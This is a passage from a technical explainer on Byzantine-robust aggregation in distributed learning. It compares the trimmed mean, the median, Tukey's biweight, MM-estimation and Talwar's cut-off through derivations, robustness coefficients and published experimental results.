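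### Setting α from the number of attackers

The usual choice in Byzantine learning is α = f/n, the smallest fraction that protects against f attackers. Efficiency rarely affects this choice. With four Byzantine workers out of 20, α is 0.2, so the server averages the middle 12 values in each coordinate, with an efficiency of about 87%. The value of f is a planning assumption, and the real number of attackers may be smaller. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) follows the common convention of assuming that exactly f workers misbehave.

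Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, gave this choice its theoretical footing. In their setting each of n workers holds m data points and computes its gradient from all of them, so one worker's error is of order 1/√m. For strongly convex training objectives, they proved that no method can have a final error below the order of

δ/√m + 1/√(nm)

The first term is the error added by the Byzantine workers, and the second is the ordinary sampling error of all nm data points. The trimmed mean reaches this order, up to logarithmic factors, if α is at least δ and at most a constant multiple of δ. The paper's bound for the median has a third term, 1/m.

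The median's extra term comes from the gap between the mean and the median of skewed data, which is roughly proportional to the spread times the skewness. When a worker averages m data points, the spread and the skewness both shrink as 1/√m, so the gap shrinks as 1/m. Adding workers does not reduce it. With 100 workers, 100 data points each and 10% of the workers Byzantine, all three terms equal 0.01 (ignoring constants). With less data per worker, the median's extra term is the largest.

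The median has two advantages over the trimmed mean. Its guarantee requires only bounded skewness, while the trimmed mean's guarantee requires the gradients' tails to fall off at least exponentially. The median also needs no estimate of δ. The trimmed mean's error bound contains α rather than δ, so trimming far more than necessary weakens the guarantee.

Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, with 40 workers, two of them Byzantine. The Byzantine workers replaced every label y by 9 − y and computed their gradients normally, so their values were moderate. With no attack, a logistic regression model trained with the average reached 88.0% accuracy. Under attack, the average fell to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean, with α = 0.05, reached 86.9%. The trimmed mean has a better theoretical rate than the median, but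 it was not more accurate in this test, which used 1,500 images per worker.

### The robustness coefficient κ

Error rates like these describe a whole training run on data with a particular distribution. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a measure for the aggregator alone that makes no assumption about the distribution. An aggregator A has robustness coefficient κ against f Byzantine workers if, for any n input vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

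‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

where x̄ is the average of the group. The condition has to hold for every group because the server does not know which workers are honest. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the honest workers' variance, wherever the Byzantine workers put their values.

No aggregator can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that n = 20, f = 4, and 16 workers send 0 while the other four send 1. The 16 zeros could be the honest group, which would then have no variance, so the aggregator must output exactly 0. But the Byzantine workers could also be four of those that sent 0. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, and its ratio to that variance is 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f).

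Allouah and colleagues proved an upper bound for the trimmed mean with f values dropped from each end:

κ ≤ 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

The proof starts with a single coordinate. The kept and honest sets differ by at most 3f values, because at most f Byzantine values survive trimming and the server drops at most 2f honest ones. Each surviving Byzantine value lies between two dropped honest values, so it is no farther from the honest average than the more distant of the two. Each survivor can be matched with a different dropped honest value that is at least as far from the average. The survivors' squared deviations therefore sum to no more than those of the dropped honest values, which are part of the honest variance. Summing over coordinates gives the same κ for vectors of any dimension.

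The corresponding bound for the median is 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))². With n = 20 and f = 4, the bound is 2.67 for the trimmed mean and 7.11 for the median, and the lower limit is 0.33.

These bounds are loose, and a more direct argument gives the trimmed mean's exact κ. Raising an input never lowers a trimmed mean, so the Byzantine workers can raise it most by sending enormous values. The server drops these and the f smallest honest values, then averages the remaining n − 2f honest values. That average can exceed the average of all n − f honest values by at most √(f/(n − 2f)) honest standard deviations. The trimmed mean's κ is therefore exactly f/(n − 2f), the best possible.

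With k values dropped from each end, where k is at least f, the same reasoning gives

κ = k/(n − f − k)

The median of 20 values is the case k = 9.

| n = 20 | Trimmed mean, k = f | Median | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 4, published bound | 2.67 | 7.11 | 0.33 |
| f = 4, exact value | 0.33 | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| f = 0, published bound | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| f = 0, exact value | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

When f = 0, the trimmed mean with k = f drops nothing and equals the average, so its κ is 0. The median's κ is still positive because the median can differ from the average even when every worker is honest. If 11 honest workers send 0 and nine send 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.45, so the median's squared error is 0.2025, which is 0.82 times the variance.

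That arrangement is very different from normally distributed data. For 20 honest workers with normal updates, the median's expected squared distance from the average is only about 0.03σ², because its errors partly cancel. Both κ and the efficiency measure distance from the honest average, but κ assumes the worst-case arrangement of honest values. κ is most appropriate when a minority of honest workers hold different data from the rest.

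The two measures can favour opposite choices of α. If the honest updates are normal and 10% of workers send huge positive values, dropping 10% from each end gives a shift of 0.21σ, dropping 20% gives 0.16σ, and the median gives 0.14σ. With 100 workers, the corresponding values of κ are 0.125, 0.29 and 1.2. Extra trimming helps when honest workers differ only by noise, but hurts when some of them differ for good reason.

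### How κ enters the training error

Allouah and colleagues also showed what κ does to a training run in which workers use momentum. Let G² bound the heterogeneity, measured as the average squared distance between the honest workers' full-data gradients and their mean. After T rounds, the expected squared length of the gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution, is at most

36κG² + C · σ · √(6κ + 1/(n − f)) / √T + smaller terms

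where C depends on the training objective and σ² is the variance of the noise from small batches.

The term 1/(n − f) comes from averaging over the honest workers. With 20 workers and four attackers it is 0.0625, while 6κ, using the exact values, is 2 for the trimmed mean and 7.7 for the median. Even for the best possible aggregator, the robustness term is 32 times as large as the averaging term. If f is zero and the trimmed mean drops nothing, only 1/n remains, so the noise falls as workers are added. For the median, 6κ stays near 6 in this bound even without attackers, although the median's variance on normal data falls as 1/n.

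When κ is of order f/n, the permanent term, 36κG², has the smallest order any method can achieve. The trimmed mean has a κ of this order as long as the Byzantine fraction is bounded away from one half.

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*, found the same structure for training with steps of fixed length and a looser assumption on the objective. Their bound includes 2σ/√(n − f) and 4κσ, which both shrink over the rounds, and 4κζ, which does not, where ζ is the bound on heterogeneity. Their κ compares plain distances, so its values are not interchangeable with those based on squared distances. With this definition, the example with zeros and ones makes κ at least 1/2 as soon as one worker may be Byzantine, so the bound cannot reflect how much easier one attacker is to handle than many.

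The trimmed mean has an advantage over the median in experiments, but the results also show that κ leaves out much of what affects accuracy. Allouah and colleagues trained a neural network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and gave the honest workers very different mixtures of digits. Without attackers, the accuracy was 98.0%. The trimmed mean beat the median under four of the five attacks they tried. The widest gap was 70.0% against 19.5%, under an attack designed to turn the update against the true gradient. When the Byzantine workers reversed the signs of their gradients, accuracy fell to 27.5% with the trimmed mean and 28.0% with the median.

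They then added nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server first replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. The lowest accuracy across the five attacks rose from 27.5% to 79.0% for the trimmed mean and from 19.5% to 75.2% for the median. The theory explains only part of this improvement. Their bound for the combined rule, 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), improves on the median's published bound when one of 20 workers is Byzantine, but not when four are. For the trimmed mean, no method can lower κ below f/(n − 2f), yet mixing still raised its accuracy. The attacks in the experiment were not the arrangements that determine κ, and mixing probably helps because it makes the honest vectors more alike before the server trims them.

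### Guessing f too low or too high

The server chooses k, the number of values to drop from each end, without knowing f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the server's guess is wrong in federated learning, where each worker takes many training steps on its own data before reporting to the server.

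If k is less than f, the trimmed mean has no finite κ. With 20 workers, four attackers and k = 3, all four attackers can send the same huge value, and one copy stays among the 14 values the server averages. Chen and colleagues proved that training can then diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size, even on otherwise easy objectives.

If an aggregator is built to withstand k attackers but fewer are present, training remains stable but is less accurate. When f of the n workers are attackers, the aggregator's κ cannot be below k/(n − f − k), a limit the trimmed mean attains. With 20 workers and four attackers, this limit rises from 0.33 at k = 4 to 0.6 at k = 6 and 1.29 at k = 9. An upper bound proved for a combination of Krum and nearest neighbour mixing is 84 times this limit.

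The lower limit also applies to training, as an example with no hostile behaviour shows. Suppose that k workers have a loss with its minimum at −1 and all the others have one with its minimum at 0. An aggregator built to withstand k attackers has to ignore the k workers, because they might all be Byzantine, so the model settles at 0. With 20 honest workers and k = 4, the correct answer would be −0.2. Any Byzantine workers follow the rules, so the whole error comes from discarding honest workers. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) had already studied the case with no attackers, and the exact values for f = 0 in the table above agree with its results.

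To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs equally among 16 workers and trained an image classifier with the trimmed mean. Either none or four of the workers were Byzantine, and those workers sent Gaussian noise. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 10%, because there are ten classes.

| Guess k | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
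|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Setting k one too low ruined training in both cases. Each noise value falls randomly above or below the honest ones. If the noise values are much larger than the honest updates, one of the four survives trimming with k = 3 only when all four fall on the same side, which happens in one coordinate out of eight. Even so, accuracy on similar data fell from 75.8% to 25.7%.

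Guessing too high did little harm when the workers had similar data. Setting k = 7 lost 1.8 points with four attackers and 2.4 points with none. With very different data and no attackers, k = 4 lost 17 points and k = 7 lost 22. A server that is unsure of f can therefore guess high if its workers hold similar data. If the data differ, guessing either too high or too low causes a large loss.

In the table, with very different data and k = 4, accuracy was unexpectedly higher with four attackers (54.6%) than with none (48.5%). The attackers' noise probably made up some of the extreme values that the server trimmed, so the server dropped fewer honest values. Attackers who sent values just inside the cuts would not have this effect, so the figures for four attackers are likely to be optimistic.

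### Against a fit to the pooled data

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the trimmed mean and the median with a fit to the pooled data, a natural standard because a server with all the data would not need to combine updates. Softmax regression predicts one of several classes, and in the sparse version most of the coefficients are zero. One trusted machine fits the model to its own data, corrects the fit with the trimmed mean or median of all the workers' gradients, and repeats.

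Their error bound for the trimmed mean has one term for the total amount of data, the same as for the pooled fit, and one for contamination. The contamination term is proportional to

(2α + δ)/(1 − 2α)

and shrinks as 1/√m in the number of data points per worker. The formula puts a price on a cautious choice of α. With 20% of the workers Byzantine, the factor is 1 at α = 0.2, 2 at α = 0.3 and 5 at α = 0.4. With no Byzantine workers it is still 0.67 at α = 0.2. If δ is at most of order 1/√n, the bound has the same order as for the pooled fit. That allows about √n attackers, close to the limit in Li and colleagues' theorem for the Huber estimator.

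The real-data test used 67,557 positions from the board game Connect-4, with three possible outcomes and 126 features. The figures below are for ten workers, two of them Byzantine, averaged over 20 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. Log loss measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One machine's own data | 66.8% | 0.772 |
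| Average | 26.8% | 20.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 0.628 |
| Median | 75.1% | 0.636 |
| Fit to pooled data | 74.5% | 0.631 |

The average did far worse than a single machine, which is a strong argument against combining updates without protection. The trimmed mean and the median differed in accuracy by 0.05 points, less than the variation between repetitions (about 0.2 points), but the trimmed mean's lead in log loss was about twice the variation between repetitions. Both rules beat the pooled fit in accuracy by 0.6 points. Robust aggregation can hardly extract more information than the full data contain, so this advantage more likely comes from differences in how the methods apply the penalty that forces coefficients to zero.

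Wang and colleagues also ran the test with 20 workers and with 30% of them Byzantine. Accuracy fell moderately in both cases and remained similar for the two rules. They used only one attack on this data set, and their theory assumes that all workers draw from the same distribution. The comparison therefore leaves out heterogeneity, the condition under which the trimmed mean and the median differ most in κ.

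## Tukey's biweight and the constant 4.685

Tukey's biweight, which Li and colleagues propose in place of the Huber function, ignores distant inputs completely. Its ψ function rises near the centre and then falls back to zero at the tuning constant c:

ψ(r) = r · (1 − (r/c)²)² for |r| ≤ c

ψ(r) = 0 for |r| > c

The matching weight in the reweighting procedure is (1 − (r/c)²)². With the usual constant, c = 4.685, the weight is 0.91 for an input one scale unit from the estimate, 0.67 at two units, 0.35 at three, 0.07 at four, and zero beyond 4.685.

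Albert Beaton and John Tukey published the biweight in 1974. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) points out that they defined it by its ψ rather than its loss. In the usual form, the loss rises from zero at the centre to c²/6 at the cut-off and stays constant beyond it. Because the loss levels off, no proper probability distribution has the biweight as its maximum-likelihood estimate. Maximum likelihood therefore cannot estimate the scale along with the centre, so the scale has to be estimated separately, usually with the MAD.

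When the fourth of the five measurements is misrecorded as 63.1, the cut-off lies 0.21 from the estimate, so the bad value gets no weight. The biweight estimate is 6.283, compared with 6.300 for the Huber estimator and 6.285 for the average of the four good values. Any fourth value above about 6.5 gives the same 6.283. A fourth value of 6.40 does more harm, because it keeps a weight of 0.6 and raises the estimate to 6.301.

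### Checking the 95% efficiency

The variance formula from the Huber section also applies to the biweight's ψ. On standard normal data, only about three values in a million lie beyond ±4.685, so we can use the polynomial inside the cut-off for all r. For a standard normal r, the averages of r², r⁴, r⁶, r⁸ and r¹⁰ are 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945.

1. The slope ψ′ is 1 − 6(r/c)² + 5(r/c)⁴, so E[ψ′] = 1 − 6/c² + 15/c⁴ = 0.75778.
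2. Squaring ψ and averaging each term gives E[ψ²] = 1 − 12/c² + 90/c⁴ − 420/c⁶ + 945/c⁸ = 0.60445.
3. The variance factor is 0.60445 / 0.75778² = 1.0526, and its reciprocal is 95.0%.

Koller and Mächler give the constant as 4.685061. The Python library statsmodels uses 4.685 by default and has a function that returns the constant for any other efficiency.

The 5% loss comes almost entirely from down-weighting the inputs inside the cut-off, whose weights average 0.92. Rejection contributes very little because the rule rejects so few honest inputs.

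### Where the pull is greatest

An input's pull grows with distance near the centre, where its weight hardly changes, and shrinks further out, where the weight falls faster than the distance grows. The slope of ψ is (1 − (r/c)²)(1 − 5(r/c)²), which is zero inside the cut-off only at r = c/√5, so the pull peaks there. For c = 4.685, the peak is at 2.10 scale units and its height is 1.34, almost the same as the Huber function's maximum of 1.345.

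Dividing the peak by the average slope gives a worst-case sensitivity of 1.77σ, compared with 1.64σ for the Huber estimator at the same efficiency. The biweight is therefore slightly more sensitive to an input at the worst distance. About 3.6% of honest workers lie beyond that distance.

The biweight handles distant outliers better than the Huber estimator. If ten of 100 workers send enormous positive values and the server knows σ, the Huber estimate with c = 1.345 shifts by 0.18σ. The biweight does not shift at all in large samples, because the ten have no influence and the honest workers' influences cancel at the honest centre. If the ten instead split equally between enormous positive and negative values, the variance factor is 1.50 for the Huber estimator and 1.17 for the biweight, which is the same factor the biweight would have with only the 90 honest inputs.

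The advantage disappears when the bad inputs move closer to the centre. Ten bad inputs out of 100, half of them 2.9σ above the centre and half 2.9σ below it, raise the biweight's variance factor to 1.70. ψ is falling at that distance, so its slope at the bad inputs is negative. This reduces the average slope, whose square is the denominator of the variance formula.

### Several solutions

Unlike the Huber loss, a loss that levels off can have several minima. Suppose σ is 1 and known, and 16 honest workers send values near 0 that average exactly 0. Three Byzantine workers send 10 and a fourth sends 170, so the average of all 20 values is 10. If the server starts the reweighting procedure there, the three workers at 10 get weight 1 and all others get weight 0. The weighted average is 10 again, so the procedure stops.

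The estimate near 0 is also a solution, and its total loss is much lower, about 22 compared with 62 at 10. The reweighting procedure cannot reach it because it only moves downhill from its starting point. Starting from the median avoids the problem, since the median of these 20 values lies among the honest ones.

A good starting point does not help if the scale is wrong. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) tests this on samples of 100 and 1,000 inputs, 40% of them outliers placed 3σ above the largest good value. With the correct scale, the biweight had no bias. With a scale much too large, it gave the outliers nearly full weight and behaved like the average. With one much too small, it settled on the outliers. The median, which does not use a scale, had a bias of about 0.97σ.

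The MAD would overestimate σ on these samples, because outliers on one side pull the median towards them and increase the distances from it. In large samples, the MAD multiplied by 1.4826 is 1.15σ when 10% of the inputs are distant outliers on one side, 1.38σ at 20%, 1.84σ at 30% and 2.88σ at 40%. At 40%, the nominal cut-off of 4.685 scale units equals 13.5σ. With 1,000 inputs, the outliers would be about 6σ from the true centre, well inside the cut-off, and the biweight would be off by about 2.3σ, nearly as much as the average.

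### MM-estimation

Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, proposed a three-stage procedure that combines a breakdown point of one half with high efficiency. He called the result an MM-estimate. The stages are:

1. Compute a starting estimate with a high breakdown point, even if it is imprecise.
2. Compute a robust scale from the residuals around that estimate, and keep it fixed from then on.
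3. Starting from the first estimate, find a nearby minimum of a redescending loss whose constant gives the desired efficiency.

The usual starting estimate is an S-estimate. Each candidate centre μ has a scale s at which the average biweight loss of the residuals is half the maximum possible loss, and the S-estimate is the μ with the smallest s. This step uses the tuning constant 1.548, which makes the average loss on normal data half the maximum when s equals σ.

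This choice gives a breakdown point of one half. Each Byzantine input contributes at most the maximum loss, so a minority of them cannot raise the average loss to half the maximum alone, however distant they are. The scale s around the honest centre therefore stays bounded. At a candidate centre far from the honest inputs, the honest majority alone would push the average above half the maximum unless s were very large, so that candidate cannot have the smallest s.

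The S-estimate is imprecise because a constant of 1.548 gives full weight to very few inputs. By the variance formula, its efficiency is 28.7%, less than half the median's. In large samples, the final estimate has the efficiency of the last stage, which is 95% for c = 4.685, however imprecise the S-estimate is.

The last stage also preserves the breakdown point. When both losses are rescaled to a maximum of 1, the one with the larger constant never exceeds the other, so the average loss at the start is at most one half, and the last stage can only lower it. If a point is so far away that every honest input lies beyond the cut-off, each honest input has a loss of 1. Honest inputs are the majority, so the average loss there is above one half, and the procedure can never reach that point.

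An aggregator needs only one centre per coordinate, so it can use the median and the MAD instead of the S-estimate and its scale. The same argument gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Half the inputs lie within one MAD of the median, where the rescaled loss for c = 4.685 is at most 0.061. The average loss at the start is therefore at most 0.53, so Byzantine workers cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far while more than 53% of the workers are honest.

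This guarantee still allows considerable error. SAS warns that outliers can heavily bias the final MM-estimate, and it offers a test that compares the scale of the residuals around the final estimate with the scale from the second stage. If they differ too much, the program recommends another method.

### REF-Diffusion

Vlaski and colleagues seem to have been the first to bring MM-estimation into distributed learning. Their "robust and efficient" method, REF-Diffusion, works without a central server. Each machine, or agent, takes a gradient step on its own data and sends the resulting model to its neighbours. It then combines the models it receives, one coordinate at a time, using the biweight, starting from the median and using the MAD as the scale.

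The experiment used 32 agents, each connected to all the others, so every honest agent combined the same 32 models. The task was linear regression with ten coefficients. At each step an agent observed ten normally distributed inputs and one output, with a noise variance of 0.01. Malicious agents computed their update normally and then added the same number to all ten coordinates.

The plots show the mean squared distance from the true coefficients during training for the biweight, the average and the coordinate-wise median. One set varies the number that a single malicious agent adds, and the other fixes that number at 1,000 and varies the share of malicious agents. Vlaski and colleagues conclude that their method matched averaging when no agents deviated and stayed robust when some did.

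Adding 1,000 creates the easiest kind of outlier for a redescending rule, which gives no weight to values so far beyond its cut-off. The 95% figure also does not strictly apply to this experiment, because it assumes normal noise. Each update came from one data point, so near the solution its noise was the product of two independent normal variables, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The paper does not state the tuning constant.

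They prove that, for a small step size, the agents' models settle close to the minimum of a weighted sum of the honest agents' training objectives. The remaining mean squared error is of the order of the step size. The proof approximates the rule as an average that gives every honest agent a weight of about 1 and every malicious agent a weight of about 0, and the theorem holds only if this approximation is accurate.

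The approximation is tolerable for honest agents, whose weights average 0.92 on normal data. Its accuracy for malicious agents depends on what they send. An update of 1,000 gets a weight of exactly 0, but one at the peak of ψ, 2.10 scale units out, gets 0.64. The theorem therefore covers agents whose updates are plainly wrong, but not those that stay within the honest range. A year later, Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir published an experiment on agents that stay within that range, using attacks designed around the sensitivity curve.

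### The case for 85% efficiency

SAS sets the final constant of its MM-estimate to 3.440 by default, for an efficiency of 85%. *Tests for Differences between Least Squares and Robust Regression Parameter Estimates* (Maravina, 2012) lists, for four efficiencies, the biweight's constant and the share of honest inputs it rejects. The other columns follow from the formulas above.

| Efficiency | c | Peak of ψ | Honest inputs rejected | Worst-case sensitivity |
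|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.44 | 1.54σ | 0.058% | 1.64σ |
| 90% | 3.88 | 1.74σ | 0.010% | 1.66σ |
| 95% | 4.685 | 2.10σ | 0.0003% | 1.77σ |
| 99% | 7.04 | 3.15σ | practically none | 2.28σ |

The reason to accept a lower efficiency is that tuning a high-breakdown estimator for high efficiency increases its bias. Gervini and Yohai (2002), in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, call this extra bias an unpleasant side-effect. In their example of regression with 10% contamination, the greatest possible bias was 0.95 for an estimator with 95% efficiency and a breakdown point of one half, and 0.83 for the least median of squares, which is very imprecise but has a bias close to the lowest attainable.

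For an aggregator, the effect is larger than the table suggests, because outliers also inflate the MAD and thus the cut-off. Suppose 20% of the workers send values at the most damaging distance. In large samples, the biweight shifts by 0.54σ with c = 4.685 and by 0.45σ with c = 3.44, while the median shifts by 0.32σ. With 100 honest workers and no attack, the smaller constant raises the typical random error from 0.103σ to 0.108σ. A server that expects this many attackers can therefore avoid 0.09σ of bias by using c = 3.44, at the expense of 0.005σ more random error.

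Worst-case sensitivity is lowest at a constant of about 3.4, where efficiency is about 85%. It rises for smaller constants because the average slope of ψ shrinks faster than the peak of ψ.

Changing the shape of ψ is another way to reduce bias. In 1997, Víctor Yohai and Ruben Zamar derived a function with the smallest maximum bias for a given efficiency. According to Maravina, it stays nearly straight over more of its range than the biweight does and then drops faster. At 95% efficiency, a standard approximation to it has a cut-off of 3.18 and rejects about 0.15% of honest inputs, roughly 500 times as many as the biweight.

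### Choosing the constant from the data

All these constants assume normal updates. Yohai (1974), in *Robust Estimation in the Linear Model*, proposed estimating the efficiency of each M-estimator in a family from the observations and using the one with the highest estimate. He proved that in large samples this does as well as the best member of the family, even though the error distribution is unknown.

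*Robust and Efficient Mediation Analysis via Huber Loss* applies the same principle to the Huber constant. The method computes the factor E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])² for a range of constants and picks the constant that makes it smallest. For heavy-tailed errors, the chosen constant can be close to zero, which makes the estimate nearly the median.

The criterion counts only variance, so under a one-sided attack it may pick the constant that lets the attackers in.

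Gervini and Yohai set a cut-off from the estimated number of outliers in the data. They start from a robust fit and divide the residuals by a robust scale. For each size above 2.5, they compare the share of scaled residuals larger than that size with the share expected from a normal distribution. The largest excess is the estimated fraction of outliers, and the method drops that fraction of the inputs, starting with the most distant, and averages the rest. If ten of 100 workers send enormous values and the others all lie within 2.5 units, the excess is 10% and the method drops those ten.

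With honest normal data, the excess goes to zero as the sample grows, so in the limit the method keeps every input and reaches 100% efficiency. A fixed cut-off of 2.5 would still discard about 1.2% of the honest inputs. The breakdown point is no lower than that of the initial estimates, and the maximum bias hardly increases. In the example with 10% contamination, the maximum bias was 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the starting estimate, least median of squares.

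The estimator reaches its full efficiency only in large samples. Their simulations of regression with two coefficients, starting from an S-estimate, gave the following efficiencies.

| Observations | Fixed cut-off of 2.5 | Cut-off from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 65% |
| 50 | 73% | 75% |
| 100 | 86% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 96% |

A server with 20 workers would gain little. With 1,000 workers it would gain more, but its cut-off on clean data would also be large. Gervini and Yohai acknowledge that the sensitivity to a vanishing fraction of bad inputs is then unbounded, as it is for the average.

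### Leaving out the factor 1.4826

Dividing by the raw MAD, which estimates only 0.6745σ, while keeping the published constant shrinks the actual cut-off by a third and lowers the efficiency. The table includes Talwar's estimator, which gives an input full weight inside the cut-off and none outside.

| Estimator | Published constant | Actual cut-off | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 1.345 | 0.91σ | 89% |
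| Tukey's biweight | 4.685 | 3.16σ | 80% |
| Talwar | 2.7955 | 1.89σ | 69% |

The mistake is easy to miss because training still works, but it makes comparisons unfair because the three estimators no longer have the same efficiency. The Huber estimator loses the least efficiency because it never discards an input. Talwar's loses the most because it now discards about 6% of the honest inputs, all from the edges, where they carry the most information about the centre.

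The opposite mistake is to use a constant meant for the raw MAD after multiplying the MAD by 1.4826. NIST's *Biweight Location*, the manual page for a statistics program of the US standards institute, deliberately uses c = 6 with the raw MAD, which gives a cut-off of about 4σ and an efficiency of about 91%. With the rescaled MAD, c = 6 would give a cut-off of 6σ and an efficiency of 98%, but far less protection than intended.

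### Few workers

The 95% figure is the limit as the number of workers grows, but a server may have only five or ten. Simulations with 1,000 samples for each number of workers show the efficiency at smaller sizes. They used the biweight's own estimate of spread as the scale, which starts from the MAD and gives distant inputs less weight. In the last column, one input comes from a distribution ten times as wide as the others' distribution, and the efficiency is relative to the average of the remaining inputs.

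| Inputs | c | Efficiency, all inputs normal | Efficiency, one input ten times as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 86% | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 5 | 6 | 94% | 48% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 87% |
| 10 | 5 | 95% | 87% |
| 10 | 6 | 97% | 84% |
| 20 | 4 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 5 | 96% | 94% |
| 20 | 6 | 98% | 93% |

With 20 inputs, the efficiencies on normal data have reached their large-sample values. Interpolating between the rows for c = 4.685 gives about 95% with 20 inputs, 94% with ten and 89% with five, compared with 70% for the median of five inputs.

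A larger constant would recover the lost precision, but it is a poor choice for a group of five. It raises the efficiency on normal data from 86% to 94% but lowers it from 68% to 48% when one input is noisy. One outlier among five values has a large effect on the scale, and a larger constant multiplies that error. The plain average would have an efficiency of only 6% with one noisy input.

If the server estimates σ with the MAD, the estimate is also too small on average in small samples, even with the factor 1.4826. The shortfall is about 17% with five inputs, 8% with ten and 4% with 20. With five workers, a nominal cut-off of 4.685σ is therefore 3.9σ on average. The large-sample formula gives an efficiency of 90% at that cut-off, without counting the MAD's variability. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) provides correction factors,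 estimated by simulation, for samples of up to 100, and reports that they improve the estimates significantly.

The server should also compute the scale once and keep it. In the simulations with five normal inputs and c = 4, the reweighting procedure failed to settle within 15 iterations in 92 of 1,000 samples when it recomputed the MAD around each new estimate, and in nine when it kept the first MAD. In most of the failures, the estimate jumped back and forth between two values. A model with millions of parameters needs a separate estimate for each one in every training round, so even a 1% failure rate would affect tens of thousands of coordinates per round. The server needs a fallback for these, such as the median.

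## Talwar's cut-off and the constant 2.7955

Tukey's biweight reduces an input's weight gradually until it reaches zero. Talwar's rule does this in a single step. An input within c scale units of the estimate gets full weight, and an input farther away gets none:

ψ(r) = r for |r| ≤ c

ψ(r) = 0 for |r| > c

The loss is min(r², c²)/2, which is quadratic up to the cut-off and constant beyond it. In the reweighting procedure, the server averages the inputs within the cut-off, moves the centre to that average, and repeats until the set of accepted inputs stops changing. When the fourth of the five measurements is misrecorded as 63.1, the server rejects it and gets 6.285, the average of the four good values.

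The loss is named after P. P. Talwar, who wrote a doctoral thesis on robust regression at Carnegie-Mellon University in 1974 and published *A Simple Method for Robust Regression* with M. J. Hinich a year later. The loss itself is older. O'Leary (1990), in *Robust Regression Computation Using Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares*, traces it to Huber's 1964 paper and credits Coleman and colleagues with naming it after Talwar in their software. Others use Huber's name. Schroth and colleagues mention "Huber type-skipped mean" as an alternative, and Jiao and Nielsen write "Huber-skip". EViews lists the function as "Talworth".

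### Deriving the constant

The efficiency is again (E[ψ′])²/E[ψ²], with the averages taken over a standard normal variable X. The denominator is the same sum as for the inner part of the Huber function:

E[ψ²] = P(|X| ≤ c) − 2cφ(c)

E[ψ′] in the numerator must include the drop in ψ from c to 0 at the cut-off. Counting only the slope of ψ, which is 1 inside the cut-off and 0 outside, gives E[ψ′] = P(|X| ≤ c). At c = 2.7955 that is 0.9948, and the efficiency would be 104%, which is impossible because no unbiased aggregator is more precise than the average on normal data. Shevlyakov, Morgenthaler and Shurygin warn in *Redescending M-estimators* that these integrals need careful interpretation when ψ is not smooth.

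E[ψ′] measures how fast the average pull falls as the estimate moves up. Suppose it moves up by a small amount ε.

1. Each accepted input pulls upward by ε less, which lowers the average pull by ε·P(|X| ≤ c).
2. The range of accepted inputs also moves up by ε. A share εφ(c) of the inputs enters at the top, each with a pull of +c.
3. An equal share leaves at the bottom, and each of those inputs had a pull of −c.
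4. The changes at the two edges therefore raise the average pull by 2cφ(c)ε.

The net effect gives E[ψ′] = P(|X| ≤ c) − 2cφ(c), the same expression as for E[ψ²]. One factor cancels, which leaves

efficiency = P(|X| ≤ c) − 2cφ(c)

This expression is also a chi-squared probability. The chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom describes the sum of the squares of three independent standard normal values, and its density is √t · exp(−t/2)/√(2π). Substituting t = x² gives the probability that such a sum is below c²:

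2 ∫₀ᶜ x²φ(x) dx

Integration by parts gives the efficiency as P(|X| ≤ c) − 2cφ(c). For 95% efficiency, a server can set c to 2.7955, the square root of 7.8147, which is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. As a check, φ(2.7955) is 0.00802, so the efficiency is 0.9948 − 0.0448 = 0.9500. MathWorks omits the fourth decimal, which makes no practical difference.

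The integral is the share of the honest inputs' total squared deviation that comes from accepted inputs. The rule rejects only 0.52% of honest inputs, about one in 193, but the loss is 5% because these inputs are the most distant and account for 5% of the total squared deviation.

### Why the constant is twice Huber's

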